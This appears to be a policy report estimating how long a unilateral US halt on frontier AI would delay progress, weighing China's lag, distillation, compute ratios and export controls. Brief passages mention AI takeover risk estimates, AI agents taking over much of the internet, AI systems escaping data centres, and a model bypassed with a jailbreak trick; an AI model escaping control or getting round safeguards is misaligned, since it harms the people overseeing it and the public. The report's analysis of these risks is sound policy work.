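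Epoch's four months look short beside the average gap of eight points, which would be nearly seven months at 14 points a year. Sudden jumps at the frontier probably explain the difference. When an American company releases a much better model, the gap in points widens at once, but the gap in months grows only as time passes. An average over a period of large American jumps will therefore look short in months.

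The high end of the estimate adds ChinaTalk's two months for unreleased models to the six to seven months that Epoch reportedly found between GLM-5.3 and Opus 5.5. CAISI's estimate of eight months for V4 Pro shows that the lag could be nearly this long even without the adjustment for unreleased models. Tom's Hardware's projection of nine months adds no independent support, because it depends on a slowdown that had only begun to show by November.

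Epoch's long-run average lag is seven months, close to the latest reported figure. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months, and ChinaTalk gives six to seven. But ChinaTalk starts from Epoch's data, and 80,000 Hours probably does too, so their agreement adds little independent support.

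## How fast China would advance without American models to follow

Nobody has observed the unaided pace of Chinese developers (the *u* in the formula for the delay), because they have always had more advanced American models to follow. Forecasters estimate it indirectly by asking how far behind China would be today if it had gained nothing from fast-following.

### From chips to months

The most quoted estimate comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington. As ChinaTalk reports it, the top American developers have about 16 times as much AI compute as the top Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Judging by how capability has risen with compute in the past, IFP thinks this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that Chinese developers recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which means training their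 models on the outputs of American ones.

Sixteen is two multiplied by itself four times, so each doubling of the compute ratio is worth 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months:

*lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(American compute ÷ Chinese compute)*

The 6.5 months that distillation recovers amount to two doublings, or a factor of four. This agrees with 80,000 Hours, which compares the benefit of distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

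If 3.25 months of progress equals a doubling of compute, the leaders gain the equivalent of 13 times as much compute every year. Their stock of chips grows much more slowly, so the conversion presumably also includes gains from better methods, which get more out of each chip.

IFP based its estimate of the value of distillation partly on experiments with DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. DeepSeek used R1's worked answers to train several smaller models, most of them from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Because R1 and the smaller models are public, outsiders can estimate how much compute a model trained without distillation would have needed to match one of the smaller models' scores.

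Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) makes that comparison on two tests, with very different results. Distillation saved several times the pretraining compute on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and multiple orders of magnitude on MATH, a set of competition problems. In IFP's conversion, a threefold saving equals about five months and a hundredfold saving almost 22, which is more than the whole lead that distillation is supposed to be closing. A factor of four is a reasonable reading of the science result but ignores the mathematics result. That is a judgment call, though probably the right one, since a general lead depends on general ability.

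Other evidence also loosely suggests that distillation reduces the compute needed by a factor of several. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text. Epoch AI treats six as an upper bound on distillation's contribution, because the developers improved other things too. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time. Epoch says it isn't clear how these savings in data and parameters translate into compute.

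The R1 experiments also differ from what Chinese developers do now. The students were small models that hadn't learned to reason at length, so they had unusually much to gain. Today's Chinese flagships already reason, so they can't make that gain again. The students also fell short of R1 by more on some tests than on others. The 32-billion-parameter student scored 94.3 per cent on MATH, close to R1's 97.3, but only 62.1 on GPQA, against R1's 71.5.

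### How much the estimate depends on its inputs

The compute ratio is as uncertain as the value of distillation. Just Security, a law and security journal, cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that gave the United States about 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14 per cent, a ratio of 5.3, which is a third of IFP's. Epoch AI uses a round figure of ten for the compute gap between rich and poor developers. In a separate analysis, IFP calculated that with no chip exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the compute produced in 2026 as China.

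The table puts each ratio through the conversion. The arithmetic is this report's, apart from IFP's own 13 months.

| What the ratio compares | American compute ÷ Chinese | Implied lead without distillation |
|---|---|---|
| National shares, October 2025 | 5.3 | 8 months |
| Compute-rich and compute-poor developers | 10 | 11 months |
| Leading developers, with rented compute | 16 | 13 months |
| Chips made in 2026, no exports or smuggling | 21 to 49 | 14 to 18 months |

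With the national shares, compute alone accounts for nearly all of the measured lag, leaving almost none to attribute to distillation. IFP's ratio is still better for this purpose, because a lead in frontier models depends on the chips that frontier developers can get, and national totals also include chips used by banks, universities and cloud customers. But using a different ratio can change the answer by months, even if the argument about distillation stays the same.

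Subtracting 6.5 months from 13 leaves 6.5, almost exactly the measured lag, but this supports the estimate less than it seems to. If American developers' unreleased models are another two months ahead, as ChinaTalk believes, the true lag is nearer nine months, and all kinds of fast-following together account for only four of the 13. And if Chinese developers also gain from copied methods and cheap data, they should be less than 6.5 months behind, unless the advantage from compute is larger than 13 months.

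A second estimate agrees with IFP's, but it comes from a centre affiliated with IFP, according to ChinaTalk's *The Case for DUV Controls*. Saif Khan of the Center for Technology and Statecraft thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports. The article puts China three to six months behind, a shorter gap than IFP's baseline, so Khan's doubling would add at most six months.

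Anthropic claims that closing the loopholes in chip controls and stopping distillation, both of which it campaigns for, could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. IFP's 13 months is near the bottom of that range. Under the same conversion, American developers would need about 170 times China's compute for a 24-month lead. A lead that long would probably also require AI to speed up American research much more than Chinese research, as Anthropic expects.

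IFP has asked frontier companies to publish how much each factor, including compute, algorithms and distillation, contributes to their progress. Until some of them do, the value of distillation is an informed guess from small experiments, which could be off by at least a factor of two either way. Distillation could therefore be worth anywhere from about three to ten months.

### What else Chinese developers gain from the leaders

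ChinaTalk uses the term "drafting" for all the ways China benefits from following American models, after the cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind another. It suggests that drafting probably saves China somewhat more time than the 6.5 months from distillation alone. A halt would affect each of the other channels differently.

**Methods**, and the knowledge that something can be done at all, reach trailing developers through papers, gossip and people changing jobs. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several developers followed with their own within months, sometimes using several times less compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of o1's compute, though it describes its figure for o1 as a guess. In biology, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins,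 within seven months. After a halt, Chinese developers could still use everything already published. But nobody would have shown them which approaches work for models more capable than those built before the halt, so they would have to run the failed experiments as well as the successful ones.

Training data and environments (the simulated tasks on which models practise) also get cheaper with age. Frontier companies pay a premium for the newest sets, and months later the vendors sell them more widely at a much lower price. In a halt, the vendors would lose their best customers and might sell their current stock to China sooner. But they would have less reason to build harder environments, because American companies would not be allowed to train the models that needed them.

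Theft is different because a stolen copy of the best unreleased American model could immediately bring Chinese developers to the level where American developers stopped. It would help them advance further only by being a better assistant for their researchers.

### Whether developers with fewer chips can out-invent the leaders

Suppose distillation helps a developer as much as having several times more compute. The rest of a tenfold gap could still close if developers with few chips were better at inventing ways to use less compute. This idea has some appeal because scarcity forces developers to be efficient, and a company with small training runs can try unproven designs knowing that a failure wastes less compute. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, is a real advance of this kind.

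Epoch AI doubts that it is enough, because companies with more compute have several advantages. They can test more ideas, since most of the compute that AI companies use goes to experiments. They also gain more from some inventions, such as the transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models), which save a larger share of compute in larger training runs. And they can hire better researchers. Early-career researchers earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for prices. The transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI.

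Epoch thinks copying doesn't close the gap between Chinese and American companies, because American companies also read Chinese papers and can download Chinese models. Even if a follower understood a new method on the day of its release, it would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would have advanced further by then. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could learn what they needed by copying.

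Chinese critics make a similar complaint about their own industry. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Zhang Yiming, ByteDance's founder, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. The Information reported that he wanted to avoid trouble with the White House. The Chinese outlet LatePost gave another reason, which was that distilling Claude would at best help ByteDance keep closing the gap and would make it hard to get ahead. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, warned in July 2024 that China would always be a follower unless it learned to do original work.

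Epoch was comparing rivals who work at the same time, and a halt would remove the richer one. Chinese developers could then take the lead by continuing to invent, even if they never invented faster than the Americans had. But world progress in methods would depend mostly on developers with perhaps a sixteenth of the leaders' compute, who have so far produced a minority of the major ideas. This is the best reason to expect Chinese progress to slow above the old frontier, and it applies regardless of how much distillation helps.

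### The case that distillation matters less

People who build AI models tend to think distillation, which is training on another model's outputs, matters less than people who write policy about it do. Beren Millidge works at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils other models. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), he argues that developers use the copied data mostly for a cold start, the early fine-tuning that prepares a model for reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. In his view, the big gains come from that reinforcement learning, which each developer has to do for itself. Millidge adds that China has plenty of experts who could write equivalent training data. He suspects that Chinese developers distil because it is much cheaper than managing people and almost as good.

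Nathan Lambert argues more narrowly, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, that the gains from distillation are uneven. He accepts that they can be very large for a skill that a developer has no training process of its own to teach, but says most distillation is routine work in which a model cleans up existing data. IAPS, a think tank that favours government action against the practice, concedes in *AI Distillation Attacks* that a teacher model's answers can interact unpredictably with what the student model has already learned and don't always improve the student.

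The scale of Chinese distillation doesn't show how much China's progress depends on American models. Anthropic says five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Reuters reviewed over 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found distillation throughout Chinese industry (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, The Straits Times). But much of the distillation Reuters describes produces small, cheap models for factories and offices, which spreads existing ability more widely and does little for the Chinese frontier. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that policymakers should establish how much distillation contributes to the threat before they write restrictions around it.

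Millidge's distinction between cold start and real training is the most serious challenge to IFP's figure, and the R1 experiments partly answer it. The Qwen students did no reinforcement learning, but they gained much of the skill of a teacher that had done plenty by learning to imitate its worked answers. American companies now use more than half their compute for reinforcement learning and related methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times. A follower that copies the results can skip some of that computation. Still, the students performed worse than their teacher, and Epoch agrees with Lambert that a developer who wants strong reasoning across many kinds of task has to build environments and run the training itself.

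If the sceptics are right that distillation is worth only a doubling of compute, it recovers 3.25 months, and IFP's model puts China almost ten months behind. The measured lag is about seven months, so something else must account for the other three. If they come from copied methods and second-hand training environments, those would run out along with distillation in a halt, and China's unaided pace would be about as low as IFP's figure suggests. Chinese developers would keep the three months only if they came from Chinese inventions. How much distillation contributes therefore matters less for a halt than for export policy, where governments have to decide whether to block that one channel.

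Millidge's point about substitutes is a stronger objection, because the measured benefit of distillation can overstate what Chinese firms would lose without it. If they could hire experts at home to write the data, they would lose money and some time, not several months of progress every year. But he admits that he doesn't know how developed the Chinese data industry is. And experts could replace American models only in fields where people still write better solutions than the best models, and the number of those fields is shrinking.

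Chinese companies also differ in how much they depend on American models. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* argues that independent developers such as Moonshot need distillation most because they are short of good data, while developers inside large technology companies can train on their own users' activity. It cites as evidence that Anthropic had not caught the large companies distilling. Anthropic has since accused Alibaba of exchanging 151 million messages with Claude in three months, which removes that evidence but does not refute the argument. The fastest developer after a halt might therefore not be the company that leads China today. If Moonshot slowed sharply but ByteDance, a large technology company, hardly slowed, the Chinese frontier would slow by less than Moonshot did.

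New defences against distillation offer a test of this. Anthropic says its defences have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99 per cent, and OpenAI says its testers now recover hidden reasoning less than 1 per cent of the time, down from 54 per cent. If those figures hold and IFP is right, the Chinese lag should grow by several months over the next generation or two of models. But the effect could be smaller. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and ChinaTalk points out that customers can still see a coding model's actions, such as editing a file or running a test, even when its reasoning is hidden. Chinese developers can train on those actions and check the resulting code themselves. A 90 per cent cut may also leave enough data, since MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens (word fragments) from Claude and about four billion were enough to distil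 R1.

### What happens when Chinese developers lose compute

On 16 November 2026, the US government started a second experiment by announcing further restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. American rules had long restricted sales of the best chips to Chinese companies but let those companies rent the same chips in other countries, mostly Malaysia and Singapore. 80,000 Hours says renting is China's largest source of American chips and expects rented chips to supply about two thirds of Chinese AI compute by the end of 2027. Since the announcement, the Commerce Department has tightened its rules on how overseas data centres rent compute to Chinese customers, according to Tom's Hardware.

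The first reported effect is the delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5, which Reuters' unnamed sources attribute to reduced access to advanced chips. Z.ai has not confirmed it in any of the accounts cited here. Tom's Hardware also relays a Bloomberg report that data centres in the region now have spare capacity, which suggests that Chinese customers actually left.

A delay of two to four months roughly matches IFP's conversion for a developer that has lost half its compute. But training takes weeks or months, so a rule issued in the second half of November can hardly explain by itself why a model due that month was late. Either Z.ai lost capacity earlier, perhaps because data-centre owners saw the rule coming, or something other than chips delayed the model. The campaign against distillation intensified during the same autumn, so nobody can cleanly separate its effect from that of the lost compute.

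The claim about Moonshot is weaker. Moonshot has released major models about six months apart, and the reported worry is that the interval could grow to a year or more. That is a forecast about Kimi K4, which Moonshot has not announced. If each major model brought the same improvement as before, doubling the interval would halve Moonshot's pace. But companies release smaller improvements between major models, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the interval overstates the slowdown.

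Both cases concern lost compute, and a halt on American model development would not take any chips away from China. They matter to the estimate because Chinese developers would now enter the halt already short of rented compute. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* argued after Kimi K3's release that China was keeping its place only by relying more on American technology. If that is right, losing newer models and losing rented chips would each make the other worse, since distillation is one way Chinese developers make up for missing chips.

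### What could speed China up after a halt

A halt would also give the Chinese government a reason to spend more on frontier AI. Money is a constraint, because China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Kyle Chan, in written testimony to the House select committee on China, says that limited capital especially holds back start-ups. He describes national programmes that mostly promote the use of AI in manufacturing, health care, education and government. Beijing could redirect some of that money to frontier development once the leading position was open, and Epoch AI sees signs in the latest Five-Year Plan that it is already moving in that direction. Subsidies would pay for data, salaries and electricity within months, but they would not buy chips that are barred from sale to China, and the country's own chip factories take years to expand.

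**Researchers** might return. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and the great majority of those who went to American institutions have stayed. Many stay for the high pay and the chance to work on the best models. A halt would take away that chance and perhaps lower the pay. Those who went home would take knowledge of methods that American companies never published, which could help China more than their labour. But most of the gain would come in the first year or two. After that, they would be competing with their new colleagues for scarce chips.

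The largest potential boost to China would come from access to more American chips. American companies that could no longer train better models would need fewer chips, and Nvidia would look for other buyers. Chips are scarce for now, and Amazon says it won't be able to meet its customers' demand for compute this year or next. Existing models would also still need chips to serve users. But if the shortage eased, the pressure to loosen export controls would grow. IFP calculated that unrestricted sales of the H200, an older but still powerful Nvidia chip, would cut the American advantage in compute made in 2026 from at least 21-fold to between 6.7-fold and 1.2-fold.

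Even the smallest change in that range, from 21 to 6.7, would give China roughly three times as much compute, which equals about five months of progress in IFP's conversion. Unless sales kept growing, China would gain those months only once, so the delay would be shorter but the later pace would be about the same. Beijing might also refuse the chips. When Washington approved H200 sales in January 2026, the Chinese government told its AI companies to hold off, to protect its own chip industry. It would probably reconsider if it thought it could take the lead in AI within a year.

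### A range for the unaided pace

IFP's 13 months is a gap, so it has to be converted into a speed. Suppose Chinese developers lost all American help on the day of the halt, while their compute and methods kept improving at the previous American rate. Using only their own resources, they would be 13 months from the point where the Americans stopped, but the help they had already received would put them only 6.5 months behind it. They would therefore take 13 months to make 6.5 months of American progress, which is half the American pace.

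The same assumption implies that China would advance at the full American pace once it passed the stopping point, which is hard to believe. Beyond that point, its speed would depend on how quickly it added chips and found new methods. The figures below are this report's estimates of that speed, as a share of the American pace without a halt. They assume that chips and methods each contributed half of American progress.

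| Case | Growth in chips | New methods | Unaided pace | ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | one third | one third | one third | 5 |
| Middle | two thirds | one third | one half | 7.5 |
| High | equal | one half | three quarters | 11.25 |

The low value, one third, applies if the November rule works and nobody loosens the controls on chip sales. The delays at Z.ai and Moonshot lend it some support, but the evidence for them comes from unnamed sources and covers only a few weeks. One third is also the bottom of the range that the AI Futures Project's estimates imply.

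One half is the best single figure for China's relative rate of progress without American models to follow. It is IFP's estimate for progress up to the frontier and the middle of the AI Futures Project's range. Beyond the frontier, the figure rests on Epoch's argument that developers with few chips don't make up for the shortage with better ideas. Neither IFP nor the AI Futures Project derived it from a case in which a leader stopped, and their agreement may partly reflect shared assumptions about compute.

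The high value requires that the sceptics of distillation are mostly right, that Chinese experts replace American models as a source of training data, and that a company like ByteDance takes over the lead. It also requires chips, either from Nvidia or from a domestic industry that grows faster than it has so far. All of this is plausible if Beijing treats the halt as an opportunity. To match the full American pace, Chinese developers would also have to produce new methods as fast as the whole industry does now, with a small fraction of its compute for experiments.

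## How long a halt by the United States alone would last

If Chinese developers progressed at half the American pace, they would need about 14 months to reach the level where a halt had stopped the Americans. The AI Futures Project is the only published source that estimates this time directly, and it puts it at about a year. Most of the other figures in the debate fall between one and two years, but they don't confirm each other because they describe different things, and several have nothing to do with a halt.

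### What the published figures measure

Direct estimates are scarce partly because, according to a ChinaTalk article from autumn 2026, nobody had combined existing work to examine how a US slowdown would affect Chinese AI. The AI Futures Project, Anton Leicht of Carnegie and Avi Parrack of Forethought have written about how the United States might slow down, and IFP has estimated how much distillation helps China.

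Three other sources give figures that a reader could mistake for estimates of how long a US-only halt would last. Anthropic, in *2028* (2026), describes the lead the United States could secure with tighter controls on chips and distillation. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 blog post, converts the American advantage in compute into a lead measured in time. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates the effect of November's rule on rented chips.

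| Source | Date | What the figure measures | Figure | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | August 2026 | Catch-up time after a US halt | About a year | Much of China's progress comes from American models and algorithms |
| AI Futures Project | August 2026 | Time that domestic pacing can buy | At most a year or so | The US speeds up again before China dominates |
| ChinaTalk | Autumn 2026 | China's lag if it could not fast-follow | 13 to 14 months | Distillation is worth about 6.5 months |
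| Amodei | September 2026 | Extra time that would greatly reduce the danger | One to two years | Developers use the time for safety work |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | Lead the US could lock in | 12 to 24 months | Tighter chip controls and much less distillation |
| Astral Codex Ten | 2025 | Lead that ten times more compute is worth | One to two years | Model quality depends mainly on compute |
| ChinaTalk | November 2026 | Lead gained from the rule on rented chips | Six months | The Commerce Department enforces the rule |

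Amodei would like to gain a year or two through a coordinated slowdown, not a halt by one country. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a secondhand account, he wrote in his November essay that American companies were rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If China progressed at half pace, it would need 12 to 24 months to close a lead of that size, so a US-only halt could in principle provide the year or two he wants. But it would use up the whole lead, which he is not willing to do.

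Anthropic's 12 to 24 months is a lead, and doubling it to get the length of a halt would be a mistake. Doubling assumes that China would move at half pace after a halt, partly because it would lose newer American models to distil. In Anthropic's scenario, the United States has already mostly stopped distillation, so a halt would deprive China of much less. If China then kept up its earlier pace, it would close the lead in 12 to 24 months.

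Astral Codex Ten's estimate is longer than the 11 months that IFP's conversion gives for a tenfold compute advantage. The post also concerns far milder measures than a halt. It estimates that the safety laws under discussion would add 1 or 2 per cent to the cost of training, which would reduce a tenfold advantage to about 9.8-fold. By IFP's conversion, that would shorten the United States' lead by three days.

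The six-month estimate for the rule on rented chips is harder to reproduce. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips supply about a fifth of China's AI compute, and a third of the compute it can use to train its most advanced models. Losing that third would set China back only about two months by IFP's conversion. The six-month estimate makes more sense if it includes chips that China would otherwise have rented later. 80,000 Hours expects rented chips to supply two thirds of Chinese compute by the end of 2027, and losing that share would set China back about five months.

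The rule might also achieve much less. Data-centre operators who already serve Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), and the Commerce Department will decide case by case. ChinaTalk doubts that the department will enforce the rule, because President Trump has since pressed Nvidia's board into reinstating its chief executive, Jensen Huang.

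### Why two of the estimates agree

The AI Futures Project's figure of one year is close to ChinaTalk's 13 to 14 months, although one is a catch-up time and the other is a lag. This is because Chinese developers who could do no better than stay 13 months behind the pre-halt American schedule would reach today's American level in 13 months.

The help they have already had doesn't change that date. They would reach today's frontier after 13 months whether they stood still for 6.5 months and then advanced at the old American pace, or moved at half that pace throughout.

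These estimates agree, but they are not independent. Both start from a similar measured lag and add several months for distillation and other borrowing. ChinaTalk takes most of its addition from IFP, and the AI Futures Project doesn't show how it gets from its raw lead to a year. The ChinaTalk estimate was also made with knowledge of the AI Futures Project's work. If IFP has misjudged the value of distillation, both estimates could be wrong in the same direction.

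Both estimates could also be too low. ChinaTalk allows two months for unreleased American models but doesn't include that time in its estimate of 13 to 14 months. If the halt let companies keep those models, China might need 15 or 16 months to match them.

The date of the halt matters too, because the frontier advances in jumps. IAPS expects a Chinese model as good as Mythos Preview in February 2027, ten months after Anthropic launched it, according to ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment*. Chinese developers have had newer American models to learn from since the launch. If a halt had begun on launch day and halved their pace, the ten months would have become 20. A halt that began just before the next big American release would leave China a much smaller gap to close.

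American companies' defences against distillation may already be having some of the effect that a halt would. The Business Times reports that they have slowed Moonshot, and that one of Reuters' sources partly blames them for the delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that anti-distillation efforts affect post-training first, and therefore the smaller releases between flagships. Restrictions on rented chips do more damage to the large pretraining runs that flagships need. On that reasoning, a halt's first visible effect on China would be weaker updates, while work on the next flagship continued.

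### How long Washington would keep the halt in place

The AI Futures Project's limit of "at most a year or so" depends on American policy as well as the speed of Chinese progress. The group assumes that the United States would resume development rather than let China take the lead.

The table covers two cases, one in which the United States resumes when China catches up and one in which it never resumes. Both cases start with China seven months behind and use the three estimates of its unaided pace from the previous section. The last two columns give the delay in reaching the level of AI that American developers would otherwise have reached one year after the halt began. These figures are calculations, not published forecasts.

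| China's pace, as a share of the American pace | China catches up after | Delay if the US resumes at that point | Delay if the US never resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 21 months | 21 months | 45 months |
| One half | 14 months | 14 months | 26 months |
| Three quarters | 9 months | 9 months | 13 months |

The starting lag matters nearly as much as the pace. If China is five months behind and moves at three quarters of the American pace, it catches up in less than seven months. If it is nine months behind and moves at one third of that pace, it needs 27 months.

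A government could also end a halt before using up its whole lead. Amodei proposed roughly this in an interview with ChinaTalk, where he imagined a two-year American lead and suggested spending six months of it on safety. He also called the argument that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down "absolutely correct". The American lead has never come close to two years on Epoch AI's measure, which is one reason he emphasizes chip controls so much.

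If China moves at half pace, each month of a halt shortens the United States' lead by half a month. David Sacks, whom 80,000 Hours quotes as saying that "every month counts", is therefore right that a halt shrinks the lead but overstates by how much. With a seven-month lead, the United States could halt for eight months and still be three months ahead, because China would gain only four.

Washington would have trouble knowing when to end the halt. The uncertainty in a single model's score is equivalent to months of progress, and Chinese developers may have better models they haven't released. Nathan Lambert goes further in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, arguing that nobody can measure the frontier. American companies would also need weeks or months to train anything new. A cautious government would probably end the halt early, since one that waited might learn from a Chinese release that it was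 already late.

### Two ways to slow down without stopping

ChinaTalk's article analyses two measures short of a halt. In one, the government restricts what companies can use to develop models, for example by limiting compute or the use of AI in AI research. In the other, companies keep developing at full speed but test finished models for longer before releasing them.

ChinaTalk expects restricted inputs to erase a sizable part of the United States' lead, but probably not all of it. One reason is that each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so a company that gives up a large share of its compute falls behind by less than one might expect.

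By IFP's conversion of compute into months, if American companies could use only half their compute for development, their 16-fold advantage over Chinese developers would fall to eightfold, and the lead it gives them would fall from 13 months to just under ten. If Chinese developers still closed half of that gap through distillation, the real lead would shrink from 6.5 months to about five. If American companies could use only a fifth of their compute, the real lead would be a little under three months.

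A cut to a fifth is less extreme than it sounds. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies spend at least 70 per cent of their compute on serving customers and 25 per cent on published safety research. That leaves 5 per cent for improving capabilities, and the group assumes that the safety research would improve them as much as another 5 per cent would. A company that now spends half its compute on development would therefore have the equivalent of 10 per cent, a fifth of the old amount.

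These results depend on the gains from distillation shrinking as the lead does. If Chinese developers always gained 6.5 months, a cut to a fifth would put them a month ahead. The gains must shrink when the lead is very small, because developers have little left to copy from models they have nearly matched. But Chinese developers might lose less than half of their gains, which would leave a smaller American lead.

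Restricting American developers' inputs would delay AI progress worldwide without giving China the lead. By the same conversion, with half their compute they would eventually run about three months behind their old schedule, and with a fifth, seven or eight months behind. As long as they stayed ahead, the world's frontier would be delayed by the same amount. A halt would probably delay it longer, but only by letting China catch up.

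If American companies instead held every new model for six more months before release, Chinese developers would be learning from models that were six months older. ChinaTalk argues that if following the Americans gains Chinese developers about six months, they could lose about that much progress, and the gap between the best public American and Chinese models might hardly change. The gap between Chinese models and the best models inside American companies would grow.

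Using ChinaTalk's own estimates, China starts seven months behind the public American frontier and nine months behind the true one.

| Progress China loses from a six-month hold | Gap to public American models | Gap to unreleased American models |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 7 months | 15 months |
| Three months | 4 months | 12 months |
| None | 1 month | 9 months |

The middle row is more plausible than the top row, which assumes that Chinese progress depends entirely on the age of the newest American models on sale. Chips and Chinese inventions also matter. The unreleased lead doesn't shrink in any row, unless lost sales leave American companies with less to spend on development. ChinaTalk expects those companies to lose revenue, but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese developers.

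The effect would probably be strongest in programming, where ChinaTalk thinks Chinese developers have copied the most. Of the 16 million Chinese exchanges that Anthropic disclosed in February, about 13 million came from a MiniMax campaign focused on programming by AI agents. Programming is also the skill that AI most needs to help build its successors.

But a release delay could not replace a halt, because American companies would still reach each new level on schedule. By the definition used here, it would not delay progress at all. It would only give the public and its defenders more time after a dangerous skill was developed and before it became widely available.

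ChinaTalk concludes that slowing down is more compatible with keeping the American lead than many people think, and that the United States could therefore regulate without first getting an agreement with China. The two cases support this conclusion for a slowdown but not for a long halt, because a developer that has stopped has no lead left after about a year.

### The argument that the year would be wasted

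For people who want to slow AI down, the main reason to doubt a US-only halt in the near future is that the extra time would come too early. The AI Futures Project criticizes its own proposal to limit compute for this reason, because most of the extra time would come at fairly low capability levels, "the opposite of what we want".

An early halt could use up the lead over China that the United States would need for a well-managed slowdown later. In the group's example of such a slowdown, which uses illustrative numbers, AI developed at full speed would take 18 months to go from fully automating programming to outperforming top experts at virtually all intellectual work, with a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Careful regulation during this period might reduce that chance to about 40 per cent while the United States stayed ahead of China. Without a lead, the United States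 would have to either rush through this period or fall behind China.

A close race might also make everyone less careful. Anthropic argues that when Chinese developers are level or close behind, companies in both countries feel more pressure to skip safety work before release, and governments become reluctant to regulate. It also says that as of last year only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results. CAISI found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. That model is from 2025, and Anthropic campaigns for policies that would hold China back, but the concern is reasonable. If the United States never resumed development, developers like these would build the most advanced models.

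Amodei is more favourable to acting now. He writes in his September essay that a pause made little sense in 2023, because studying the models of the time would have taught researchers as little about dangerous AI as studying bacteria would teach psychologists about people. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He also worries that within six to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents could be able to take over much of the internet. If he is right, the year after a halt now would be quite useful, although a year gained by halting at a higher level of capability might be more useful.

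Staff at the AI Futures Project disagree about whether to slow AI development sharply today. Some think it would clearly be good, and others think it would be neutral or only slightly good. Part of the disagreement comes from their forecasts of when AI will automate programming. Someone who expects this in 2027 thinks the dangerous stage is about to begin, while someone who expects it in 2030 would rather save the US lead for later.

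### What better security would change

The United States could lose its lead even without a halt, because somebody could steal its models. The AI Futures Project says that American companies are far from being able to keep out a determined government, so racing ahead could give China superhuman AI right after the Americans built it. The argument about wasted time assumes that the United States would keep its lead if it didn't halt.

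The AI Futures Project doubts that slowing down early must leave less room to slow down later, because it thinks a halt spent on security could preserve more of the lead. Suppose the United States doesn't halt, keeps its seven-month lead, and builds a far more dangerous model in 2028. If Chinese spies copy the weights in the first week, the lead shrinks to one week. Now suppose the United States halts for eight months, spends the time on security, and resumes with a three-month lead. If nobody can steal its next models, it will have a much longer lead when it builds the more dangerous one.

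Astral Codex Ten similarly argues that ordinary safety laws can help protect against spying. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report how they protect unreleased weights, and measures that stop an AI system from escaping a data centre also make it harder for spies to get in. Better security is also one of Anthropic's reasons for postponing the pretraining of its next model.

All this assumes that companies would use a halt to improve their security. A ban on training would not force them to, and they would have less commercial reason to spend money on it, since there would be no new models to protect. A law that allowed companies to resume only after they had passed a security test would do more to improve security.

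### Would China slow down too?

The AI Futures Project also hopes that China would follow an American slowdown, because China's leaders want AI to develop safely too. Even if China didn't follow at first, American experience with domestic rules could help in designing an international agreement later. IFP recommends that the US government use its talks with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of checking compliance.

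China has slowed its AI companies before. Matt Sheehan of Carnegie says that in 2023 they held back models for three to six months while regulators wrote the first rules on generative AI and worked through approvals, according to ChinaTalk. The approval process has since become a burdensome set of tests, mostly about political content. He thinks the same process could be used to regulate models that are good at hacking.

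The Chinese government may also be less focused on the frontier than Washington assumes. Astral Codex Ten describes a plan to accept a lag of one or two years in models and win by putting AI into factories, drones and robots. A government with that plan might not rush to take the lead. But some Chinese companies want it. When Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese developer would match Anthropic's Fable in early 2027, Z.ai's Tang Jie replied that it "won't take that long", according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Smaller companies such as Z.ai and Moonshot are unprofitable and must keep releasing models to raise money.

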